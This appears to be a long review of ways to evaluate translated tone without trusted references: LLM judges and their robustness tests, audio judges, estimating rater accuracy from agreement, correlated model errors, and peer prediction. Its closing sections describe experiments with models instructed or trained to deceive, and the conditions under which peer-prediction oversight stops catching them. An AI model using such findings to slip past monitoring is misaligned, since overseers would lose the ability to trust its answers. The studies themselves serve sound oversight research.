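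All ten systems did worse on purpose and tone than on literal content, and worse again on social fit. The averages across the ten, as rounded percentages of questions met, were:

| Layer | Into Korean | Into Indonesian | Into Bengali | Into Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal content | 83 | 84 | 85 | 70 |
| Purpose and tone | 67 | 75 | 72 | 57 |
| Social fit | 56 | 66 | 68 | 51 |

The dedicated systems had little chance of scoring well on the upper layers because they weren't told who was speaking to whom. But the language models had that context and their scores fell too, so missing context can't be the whole explanation. Part of the decline may come from how the checklists were written. The instructions called for at least one social-fit question based on a predicted cultural failure, so the third layer contains questions designed to expose translators' mistakes. The table is good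 evidence that a system can get the content right and the tone wrong, but the size of the gap depends on how hard the questions are.

### High marks for a cold translation

One of the Indonesian lines means roughly "Zhiya, we can't change things that have already happened." Google Translate produced a Korean sentence with the same literal meaning. CometKiwi, a widely used program that scores a translation by comparing it with the original, gave it 0.895, which put it in the top quarter. The translation met 2 of the 23 questions on the checklist, and the main complaint was that it was too cold for a scene that needed warmth.

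A score of 2 out of 23 probably exaggerates the damage, since several questions likely concerned the same coldness. Google Translate also had no information showing that the scene needed warmth. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger system with full context, sometimes failed in the same way. In one Bengali scene, a superior puts sarcastic pressure on a subordinate. Gemini gave the line polite Korean endings that made it read as a genuine question. In another scene, it turned casual Korean between friends into formal Arabic. CometKiwi placed both translations in its top quarter, and two other metrics, which list errors, listed none for either.

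Haznitrama and Oh compared the checklist with four such metrics, none of which needs a reference translation. Across the outputs of all ten systems, the metrics' correlations with the checklist ranged from 0.30 to 0.53. Most of this correlation came from differences between systems, because a poor translator scores badly on every measure. The correlation within a single system was weaker for better systems and close to zero for the two strongest.

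Some of the shrinkage is expected with any measure, because a strong system's translations vary less in quality, which leaves less for a metric to track. But the failures are still real. Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that each metric put in its top quarter, between 10 and 12 per cent scored 0.6 or less on the checklist. In the bottom quarter, between 62 and 70 per cent scored at least 0.9, though this is less striking because most of this system's translations scored well.

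The checklist scores also changed in response to instructions that ought to affect them. On a set of difficult scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations passed 40 per cent of the questions when it was told to translate literally and not adapt the tone, and 75 per cent when it was told to convey the speaker's intent and given notes on both cultures. But those notes came from the same material that the checklist writer used, so the translator had in effect seen some of the marking scheme.

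### Four tests for the judge

The judge read the scene, the original line, the translation and a simulated reply from the listener, then answered each question with a short reason. Haznitrama and Oh put three candidates for this job through four tests. Like the coherence checks, these tests don't require anyone to know the true tone of a line. With the question "Would her brother hear this as a reproach?", the tests would go like this:

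- **Removed evidence.** The tester deletes what the judge needs, such as the translation itself, and checks whether it still answers "yes".
- **Rewording.** The question becomes "Would her brother take this as a telling-off?", and the answer should stay the same.
- **Reversed polarity.** The question becomes "Would her brother take this as sincere praise?", and the answer should flip.
- **Planted violation.** The tester changes "Oh, well done" to "Well done, I'm proud of you". The answer about the reproach should change, while the answers about content should not.

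All three candidates passed the first test. The others gave these results:

| Judge | Answers changed by rewording | Accuracy lost under reversed polarity | Planted violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 81% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro looks as good as the others on rewording and planted violations, but its accuracy fell from 96.6 per cent on the original questions to 38.6 per cent on the reversed ones, which is worse than tossing a coin. A judge that always ignored the reversal would have scored 3.4 per cent, because its right answers would have become wrong and its wrong ones right. If we assume that DeepSeek V4 Pro either answered each reversed question as accurately as an original one or ignored the reversal, then it ignored the reversal (96.6 − 38.6) / (96.6 − 3.4), or about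 62 per cent, of the time.

The wording of the judge's instructions may partly explain this fault. The judge has to decide whether the translation "successfully meets" each criterion, which a model could take to mean whether the translation is good. If so, the fault would do less harm on the real checklists, where "yes" always means success. The researchers still ruled out DeepSeek V4 Pro as their main judge, which was sensible because a judge that answers the wrong question can't be trusted. They chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, although GPT-5.4 had caught more of the planted violations.

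Planted violations are the most informative of the four tests for an overseer with no reference, because the overseer knows where the errors are. All three judges caught fewer violations of social fit than of literal content, so they were least reliable on the quality where the translations were weakest. An overseer who can't read the language would also need a model to write the violations, and would have to trust that a version meant to be less warm actually was.

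### Comparing the judge with people

Unless we compare its verdicts with people's, this method gives only one model's opinion of another. Haznitrama and Oh couldn't find annotators who were fluent in both languages of each pair, so they recruited eleven native speakers of the target languages, who saw the translation and the question but not the original line. The annotators gave the same answer as Gemini 3.1 Pro 75.4 per cent of the time, and the same answer as GPT-5.4 69.2 per cent of the time.

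Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each say "yes" to 80 per cent of questions at random will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of them. *Kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The annotators and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.403, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59 per cent agreement:

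(0.754 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.403

So they covered about 40 per cent of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, which Haznitrama and Oh call moderate.

The annotators agreed no better with one another. Pairs working on Indonesian agreed 70 per cent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.09. Kappa was 0.13 for Bengali and 0.28 for Korean. The researchers attribute the low values to the large share of "yes" answers and deny that the annotators were answering at random. They are right that such a large share lowers kappa, but agreement of 70 per cent, where chance would give about 67, is weak evidence that people can answer these questions consistently. A yes-or-no question also forces a choice when both answers are defensible, a problem Guerdan and colleagues warned about in rating tasks generally.

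Haznitrama and Oh summarise agreement with the judge as lower for social fit than for literal content, but this did not hold in every language. Agreement fell from 84 to 70 per cent in Bengali and from 76 to 67 in Indonesian, but stayed near 88 in Arabic and rose from 73 to 79 in Korean.

The more basic problem is that the annotators couldn't see the original. They judged that between 18 and 43 per cent of the question groups, depending on the language, needed knowledge of the source. A Korean reader can confirm that a sentence sounds cold, but can't tell whether the Indonesian speaker was being warm. This may be why the judge was stricter than the annotators. The researchers estimated that matching the annotators would raise the judge's average score by 12 to 19 points in Indonesian, Korean and Bengali, and by 2 in Arabic. Either the judge was too harsh or the annotators passed fluent sentences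 that had lost the original tone. This check can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't establish whether the speaker's tone survived the translation, which is what the checklists are meant to measure.

### The same words in a different voice

A judge scoring a written translation has only the words. If Léa says *C'est malin* aloud, her brother can also hear whether she is laughing. A judge that accepts audio might use the laughter too, or it might guess the tone from the transcript alone.

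To find out which, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, 2026) kept the words fixed and changed only the voice. They had a speech synthesiser say each of 189 emotionally neutral sentences in two contrasting ways, such as angry and sad. For each version they prepared a suitable reply from a voice assistant. The judge heard one recording and both replies, and had to choose the better reply.

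Léa might laugh in one recording and snap in the other. Her brother's two replies could be "Go on, enjoy yourself" and "I'm so sorry, I'll get them back." A judge that ignores her voice has no reason to choose differently for the two recordings. If it picks the same reply both times, it is right once and wrong once, so it scores 50 per cent however well it reasons about the words.

Most of the eleven models tested were close to that. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 55 per cent with a plain instruction and 65 per cent when told to consider only tone of voice. It scored 91 per cent in an easier format, in which the judge heard both recordings and had to match them to the two replies.

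The recordings therefore contained enough information for the judge to use, but it mostly failed to use it when given one recording at a time. Matching only requires comparing clips, such as deciding which of two sounds angrier, while judging a single clip requires some idea of how angry it must sound to count as angry. An evaluator normally has just one recording of what Léa said, so a judge's success at matching is a poor guide to how it will do in practice.

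People found single recordings difficult too. Eight listeners had a median score of 63 per cent, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. The only listener with a perfect score was one of the researchers, who heard 25 items. The "correct" reply is the one written for the emotion the synthesiser was told to produce, so the synthesiser may have caused some of the errors.

A second task used conversations of about ten turns. Each had two versions with the same words up to the final reply, but the user began to sound frustrated at a different point in each. The better reply addressed whatever had gone wrong just before the frustration began. Five listeners scored a median of 90 per cent, while no judge scored above 55 per cent, even with a hint to track the change in emotion. Gemini 3 Flash reached 79 per cent when it had the same hint and could compare both versions. The gap between the listeners and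 the judges is too large to be explained by faulty recordings.

To find the step at which each judge failed, Miller and colleagues then asked it separately to name the emotion in the recording and to choose a reply when the emotion was given in writing. On the single sentences, GPT-4o often failed to identify the emotion. Gemini 3 Pro still chose the wrong reply on 26 per cent of the items where it had passed both tests, so an evaluator who tested only the separate skills would have overrated it.

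The pattern of failures was much the same when the researchers replaced the synthetic voices with recordings of human actors, so artificial speech alone doesn't explain the failures. Newer judges may well do better, and an evaluator can check this with the same test.

### Letting the words vary as well

People who feel differently usually choose different words. *StanceBench* (Wang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) tested audio judges on 2,431 improvised conversations. The speakers, mostly actors, had instructions to be, for example, "approachable" or "aloof". The judge heard a speaker and chose between two descriptions, such as warm or cold. The speaker's instructions determined the correct answer, so it was closer to what the speaker intended than to what listeners perceived.

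The researchers covered nine attitudes and scored each judge by AUROC. For warmth, this is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen "warm" speaker a higher warmth score than a randomly chosen "cold" one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The five judges scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on empathy, between 0.66 and 0.81 on warmth, and between 0.50 and 0.72 on honesty. The low honesty scores are unsurprising, because an actor who plays a manipulator well will often sound sincere.

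Wang and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two descriptions in opposite orders. One judge, Granite, worked from a transcript and changed its answer on honesty in 29 per cent of segments when the order was reversed. Its AUROC there was 0.50, no better than guessing. The small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rarely changed its answers on warmth and several other attitudes, but it was no more accurate than less consistent judges. The researchers also dropped conversations in which a judge reversed itself on more than a fifth of the segments, so the published scores somewhat overstate how well the judges performed.

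To measure what the voice contributed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was given either the audio or only a transcript. Without the audio, its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on warmth and from 0.71 to 0.63 on honesty, but rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on staying calm in a conflict. These small differences suggest that the judge got most of its information from the words. Unlike the test with fixed words, this one can't show whether the voice held more information that the judge failed to use.

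The judge's correlation with human listeners on warmth fell much further without the sound, from 0.81 to 0.24, so listeners may have relied on the voice more than the AUROC figures suggest. But people rated only 122 items across all nine attitudes, so the correlation for any one attitude is very rough.

### What each judge overlooks

The tests so far show whether a judge is unreliable, but not what kinds of tone it misses. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) is unusually specific about what judges miss. The paper studies 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote in everyday conversation, chosen by a poll of the films' audiences. For each line, a human expert approved a good translation and a short analysis of why the line is funny or hard to translate.

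They had language models translate the films into English under six conditions, ranging from no help to the approved translations themselves. The first author, a native Russian speaker, scored the 71 lines without knowing which condition had produced them. The researchers then checked whether automatic scores ranked the conditions in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. For the translations by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the averages over the five films were:

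| Scoring method | Whole film | The 71 lines only |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.18 | −0.67 |
| xCOMET | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| MetricX | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, no analysis | −0.21 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, with analysis and approved translation | – | +0.80 |

A few dozen lines have little effect on a score that also covers thousands of routine ones, so it makes sense that the whole-film scores failed. But the three metrics did no better on the quoted lines alone. They gave higher scores to versions close to the Russian wording, so translations that had missed the joke tended to score better. The judge's +0.80 is partly due to an easy case, because the judge was given the approved translations when it graded the condition that used them. Without that condition, the figure is +0.67.

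The judges overlooked different things, even when given the same analysis. In *The Diamond Arm*, two lines are funny because their grammar is non-standard, and the approved versions begin "'Twasn't my fault!" and "No! I ain't doing no such thing!" Sonnet 5.5 treated standard English there as a major error, as the human did, while GPT-5-mini treated it as a minor error at most. GPT-5-mini also never flagged the loss of rhyme in a lottery slogan, which Sonnet 5.5 did. Sonnet 5.5 was weak on allusion. In *Carnival Night*, a drunk astronomy lecturer remarks that five stars are best of all, which a Soviet audience would take as a reference to cognac. Sonnet 5.5 seldom penalised translations that lost this reference.

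The reasons a judge gives may not match its scores either. One character mocks a man with a bandaged eye by calling him "Kutuzov", after a Russian commander. Claude Opus 5.5 changed this to "Nelson" for English viewers, and the human approved. Sonnet 5.5 wrote that the change was legitimate, but when two translations were identical except for that name, it marked a major error only in the one with "Nelson". An overseer who relies on a judge's explanations to decide whether to trust its scores could easily be misled.

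### How noisy is the judge?

A judge can also give the same translation different scores on different runs. Zamaraeva and colleagues measured this by having the judge grade each translation twice. They also had each model translate the same film several times, because the translations vary too. Their score is the number of major errors per line, with a minor error counting as a fifth of a major one. For GPT-6 Sol, the standard deviation was 0.076 between translations and 0.085 between runs of the judge.

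Suppose an evaluator compares two conditions, with *T* translations in each and *E* runs of the judge on each translation. The variance of the difference between their average scores is about

2 × (0.076² / *T* + 0.085² / (*T* × *E*))

The smallest difference the evaluator can detect with 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 times the square root of this. With three translations and two runs, it is about 0.16. On one film, the approved analyses cut GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.62 to 0.09, so three translations were more than enough. On another, the analyses beat a simple list of character descriptions by only 0.05. Detecting a difference that small would take about 29 translations in each condition.

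The formula also shows that, for the same total number of judge runs, adding translations lowers the detectable difference more than rerunning the judge on existing ones. Running the judge four times on each of three translations lowers the detectable difference from 0.16 to 0.14, while running it twice on each of six translations lowers it to 0.11. Extra runs reduce only the judge's own noise, while new translations also reduce the noise from variation between translations.

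Neither corrects for something the judge misses every time. GPT-5-mini's scores failed to account for the lost rhyme on every run, so averaging a hundred of them would give a very precise number that still didn't account for it.

### When the judge's blind spots are in the checklist

Haznitrama and Oh used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the checklists and grade the answers, and it was also one of the ten translators. They checked whether it favoured its own translations by comparing its scores with those of two other judges. It scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than one judge did and 2.4 points lower than the other, which showed no sign of favouritism. But all the judges used the same checklists, so the comparison couldn't reveal wrong or missing questions.

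Suppose a model always treats *C'est malin* as a compliment. Its checklist for Léa's remark after the blunder includes "Does the translation convey sincere admiration?" As the judge, it gives full marks to "What a clever idea, love!" and marks down "Oh, well done" for sounding sarcastic. This judge could pass all four tests described earlier, because they check whether it applies a question correctly, not whether the question is right. It would detect a missing translation, keep its answer after a rewording, flip its answer to a reversed question, and detect a planted loss of admiration.

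Missing questions are harder to find. If the question writer doesn't notice that a slogan rhymes, there will be no question about rhyme, and a translation that loses the rhyme can still score 1. Haznitrama and Oh asked annotators to rate how worthwhile the groups of questions were, and the averages ranged from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5. But rating the questions on a list doesn't reveal which ones are missing, especially to people who can't read the original.

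Having a human approve the analyses reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The expert in the film study approved every analysis. For one film, *The Pokrov Gates*, the judge ranked the translations GPT-5.2 made with those analyses above all the others except the approved translations, but the same expert, scoring blind, ranked them last. The model had sometimes turned one sarcastic remark, "Some cook you are!" in the approved version, into a plain insult such as "You helpless oaf!" Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that their judge measures how well a translation follows the analysis, and can misjudge a translation that follows it badly or finds an equally good solution of its own.

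An evaluator can have one model write the questions and another answer them, which helps as long as the two don't make the same mistakes. To find missing questions in a rehearsal language such as French, fluent readers can write down what matters about a line before they see the model's checklist, and the team can count how many of their points the checklist left out. This needn't take much expert time, since the expert work in the film study took each annotator less than a day per film. For a language it can't read, the team would have to assume that the model leaves out about as much as it does in French.

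## Comparing the answers of several models or readers

An overseer can ask several models or readers about the same remarks and count how often they agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the agreement rates alone show how accurate each one is, even when the overseer can't tell whether any single answer is right.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three raters, who may be people or models, label the same remarks "ironic" or "sincere". The calculation needs two assumptions. Each rater is equally likely to err whichever label is correct, and the raters err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any likelier. If two raters have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

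agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Two raters give one equation with two unknowns, but three raters form three pairs and so give three equations with three unknowns.

As an illustration, let raters 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of the remarks, raters 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and raters 2 and 3 on 62 per cent. Writing *q* for 2*p* − 1, the equations are

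*q*₁*q*₂ = 0.48  *q*₁*q*₃ = 0.32  *q*₂*q*₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *q*₁² = 0.64, so *q*₁ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90 per cent of the time. Then *q*₂ is 0.6 and *q*₃ is 0.4, so rater 2 is right 80 per cent of the time and rater 3 is right 70 per cent of the time.

The equations have a second solution, in which every *q* is negative and the accuracies are 10, 20 and 30 per cent. This solution describes raters who usually swap the two labels, like the swapped model that passed every coherence check. To rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that the raters are right more often than not.

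The estimates are also noisier than ordinary scores. With 300 remarks, the standard error for rater 1 is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the evaluator could mark the answers directly.

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method, which allows for a rater being better at one label than the other. It estimates each rater's *sensitivity* (the share of ironic remarks the rater calls ironic) and *specificity* (the share of sincere remarks the rater calls sincere). For irony, a computer would start with provisional labels, such as the majority vote, and estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity as if those labels were correct. It would use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each remark is ironic, then repeat both steps until the estimates barely changed. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection*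 (2022) applies the method to computer models that detect seizures in newborn babies.

The recalculation gives more weight to more accurate raters. Suppose rater 1 labels a remark "ironic", the other two label it "sincere", and the two labels are equally common overall. With the accuracies above, the odds that the remark is ironic are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.96. This method therefore treats the remark as almost equally likely to be ironic or sincere, whereas a majority vote would label it sincere.

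The repeated steps may settle on a solution that is better than its close neighbours but not the best overall. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) presents a method that avoids much of this repetition. Given the share of remarks that are ironic, the method calculates every sensitivity and specificity directly, so the evaluator only has to estimate that share.

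Doctors have a similar problem when no definitive test for a disease exists. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes a method that applies the same tests to several populations. It assumes that each test is equally accurate in all of them and, like Dawid and Skene's method, that the tests err independently. An evaluator of tone could use complaints and thank-you letters as the populations, since they probably contain different shares of irony, but a rater might well be better at spotting irony in one than in the other, which would violate the first assumption.

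### When every rater misses the same irony

Now suppose that all three raters misread the same 20 per cent of the remarks as sincere, and behave as before on the rest. They agree on every one of the shared mistakes, so raters 1 and 2 now agree on 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.74, or 79.2 per cent. The other two agreement rates rise to 72.8 and 69.6 per cent. Solving the same three equations gives:

| | Accuracy estimated from agreement | True accuracy |
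|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 91% | 72% |
| Rater 2 | 85% | 64% |
| Rater 3 | 78% | 56% |

The raters have become much worse, but their estimated accuracies have gone up. The agreement rates can't reveal this, because three independent raters with accuracies of 91, 85 and 78 per cent would produce the same rates. Labelling more remarks would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Adding a fourth rater would give more equations than unknowns, and a conflict between the equations would show that some assumption was false. But if the raters were all about equally accurate, the equations could still be consistent even with a false assumption.

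Raters could make this kind of mistake about tone if they all relied on the same pocket dictionary or, like the readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study, shared an impression that the author did not have.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

The broadest measurements come from general multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

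With only two labels, raters who are both wrong about an item always give the same wrong answer, so it matters how often their errors fall on the same items. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews as positive or negative. The reviewer's star rating determined the correct label. Each model was right about 95 to 97 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, pairs of models would have agreed on about 92 or 93 per cent of the reviews, but they agreed on more than 98 per cent.

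Putting those agreement rates into the three equations gives an accuracy of about 99 per cent for each model. An evaluator without the star ratings would expect about one error per hundred reviews from each model, but the true number was between three and five.

In French, each of the three models misread between 14 and 21 positive reviews as negative, but only 2 negative reviews as positive. Most of the misread positive reviews contained a word such as *mais* ("but") or *malheureusement* ("unfortunately"), so the models seem to have given too much weight to complaints in otherwise positive reviews.

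mDeBERTa, an older and smaller kind of model, made mostly different mistakes, with only about a quarter of the errors overlapping. Yet using it as the third rater wouldn't correct the estimates for the other two models. It agreed with each of them on about 91 per cent of the reviews. From the agreement rates, the equations put mDeBERTa's accuracy at about 92 per cent, close to its true average of 90, but still put the other two at 99, because the calculation treats the extra agreement between the two similar models as a sign that both are accurate. To avoid this, an evaluator needs three raters who all make different mistakes.

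When a tone is rare, raters can agree on nearly every item by never reporting it. In *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), four models labelled Bengali social media comments for sarcasm. In a sample of 500, people marked 35 as sarcastic, while Claude marked 33, ChatGPT 12, Grok 7 and Gemini 2. On average, the models missed three quarters of the comments people had marked. The models usually agreed because they usually answered "No", and their agreement was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of about zero). They had instructions to answer "No" when unsure, which probably led to more "No" answers, but the human annotators had the same instructions.

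Li and colleagues found that models agreed with one another about emotions more than human readers did. Unanimous models can still be wrong. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models checked emotion labels for short passages. When all three gave the same answer, they matched the majority of human annotators 65.8 per cent of the time. That was higher than the rate across all passages, so unanimity carried some information.

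The models may also rely on the same misleading clue. In *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), models from different developers treated high pitch and irregular pauses as signs of sarcasm, although the sarcastic speakers in the English and Mandarin recordings didn't sound like that. Changing only the pitch and pauses of sincere speech made the models label up to 60 per cent of it sarcastic. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) found in *PILAPS* that models were more prone than people to take remarks in written dialogue literally. The strongest of their eight models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, still identified irony in television dialogue 95 per cent of the time in both English and Chinese, so a strong model may have few of these errors in common with other models.

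Some of the errors that models appear to share may be defensible readings. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, found that four models all struggled with lines containing negations or exclamation marks. In one set of everyday dialogues, they mislabelled nearly half of these lines. But when four people relabelled samples from the datasets, at least four of the five labels, including the original, matched in only 35 per cent of cases. The researchers concluded that many of the models' "wrong" answers were defensible. If they are right, studies that score against a single label overstate how often models share a misreading.

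### Adding more raters

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. The formula for *k* judges, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors, is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. Dawid and Skene's method and other ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between this panel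 and a panel of independent judges.

The task wasn't about tone, so the exact figures may not carry over. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so adding people to a panel may help more than adding models. Asking a single model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

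An evaluator might hope to solve the problem by choosing models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may not help much. If two raters accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

*e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

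Suppose two raters each accept 20 per cent of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2 per cent, but halving each rater's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 within families of open models and 0.26 between families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. In their study, pairing models from different families reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly.

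So a model's accuracy usually matters more than which company made it. More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, which cancels some of the benefit but probably not all. In the illustration, two raters with 10 per cent error rates would both be wrong about only 6.4 per cent of false claims, even if the correlation between their errors rose to 0.6.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the correct answers. The evaluator asks two raters about a pair of opposite claims, such as "Léa means this literally" and "Léa doesn't mean this literally". If both raters accept both claims, they must share a mistake. After the researchers corrected for the models' bias towards "yes", this check revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the models' shared errors. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and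 rejected the true one. The shared misreadings in the table are all consistent mistakes, so the check would miss them.

A trial in French would let the team check the accuracies estimated from agreement against those that French speakers find. If the equations give 91 per cent and the speakers find 72, the estimate is 19 points too high in French. The team should expect a similar or larger error in a language that its models know less well.

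### Peer prediction

Scoring readers by how often they agree puts perceptive ones at a disadvantage, because a reader who notices a tone that most people miss will often disagree with the majority. *Peer prediction* instead scores an answer by how much it helps predict others' answers.

A well-known relative is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004 for questions without a known answer. Each person answers the question and also estimates what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

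log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second term rewards people for accurate estimates. To illustrate, suppose 30 per cent of readers say that Léa's text message is teasing, but the average prediction was 15 per cent. Using natural logarithms, "teasing" earns log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69. If 70 per cent say "annoyed" and the average prediction was 85 per cent, that answer earns −0.19. The minority reading wins because it is more common than people expected.

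The scheme encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Readers who hear teasing will usually expect more teasing votes than other readers do. To each reader, the honest answer therefore seems the most likely to be surprisingly common. The argument depends on having many respondents with the same background beliefs.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Each round has three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer earns the score. The *target* is another model that answered the same question. The *expert*, which can be much weaker than both, predicts the target's answer twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source earns the improvement:

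score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

The models take turns as source and target, and a model's total score is the sum over all targets and experts. Suppose the expert estimates a 50 per cent chance that the target will call *C'est malin* ironic, then raises this to 80 per cent after reading the source's answer. If the target does call it ironic, the source scores log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the source's answer had lowered the expert's estimate to 40 per cent, the source would have scored −0.22.

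A well-informed answer can help the expert predict a mistaken one, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A poorly informed answer can't help as much in predicting a well-informed one. The method therefore doesn't simply reward similar answers.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a greater reward. The proof assumes a *shared prior*, where all participants and experts begin with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. The researchers call this assumption unrealistic, since people have different experiences and models have different training data.

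"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, which may be wrong. A model that mistakes Léa's reproach for a compliment is still honest if it reports that reading, and the theorem includes no penalty for the mistake. The theorem also doesn't rule out swapped labels. If every model exchanged "ironic" and "sincere", and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well and earn the same scores.

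### Experiments with deceptive models

The experiments used 37,079 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science, law and medicine. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it by training the model to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The answers came from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters.

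This training restored most of the lost accuracy. Replacing the scores with a judge model's ratings worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. This is striking because the small expert would be a poor judge of most of these questions. But it only had to predict what another model would write, given three earlier questions and answers.

A second set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers argue that a strong expert gains little from the source because it can work out the answer alone, whereas a weak expert depends on the source. A misleading answer therefore harms the weak expert's predictions more and gets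 a lower score.

With a larger expert, the advantage disappeared. When Qiu and colleagues correlated the scores with whether individual answers were correct, they found:

| | 0.135 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Judge model | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but the pattern suggests that an evaluator who has a capable and trustworthy judge should use it. Peer prediction is more attractive when no such judge exists. An evaluator who uses it should still try several experts on questions with known answers, as the researchers recommend, because a poor choice of expert can make the scores misleading.

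The method also worked less well when deception was common. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once half the group was deceptive. A 0.36-billion-parameter expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Further tests used models from different families and a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people. Smaller experts did better there too, so the main result doesn't depend only on honest answers resembling one another.

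### What carries over to tone

None of the datasets tested judgements of tone, and the results by subject aren't encouraging. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method resists deception better in science and mathematics because models' background beliefs differ less in those subjects. Beliefs about tone probably vary more, since conventions of tone differ between communities.

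A constructed example shows what the score would reward. Four models classify the speakers of French remarks as pleased or annoyed. Half the remarks use approving words and half use disapproving ones. Three of the models rely on the words alone. The fourth also detects irony, which reverses the tone of 30 per cent of the remarks of each kind. The expert knows how each model judges tone.

The expert can predict one literal model's answer with certainty from another's, so that answer scores log 2, or 0.69. The fourth model, the only accurate one, matches the literal models only 70 per cent of the time, so its answer scores 0.08. Averaged over the three possible targets, each literal model scores 0.49 and the accurate model scores 0.08, so training on these scores would teach the models to ignore irony.

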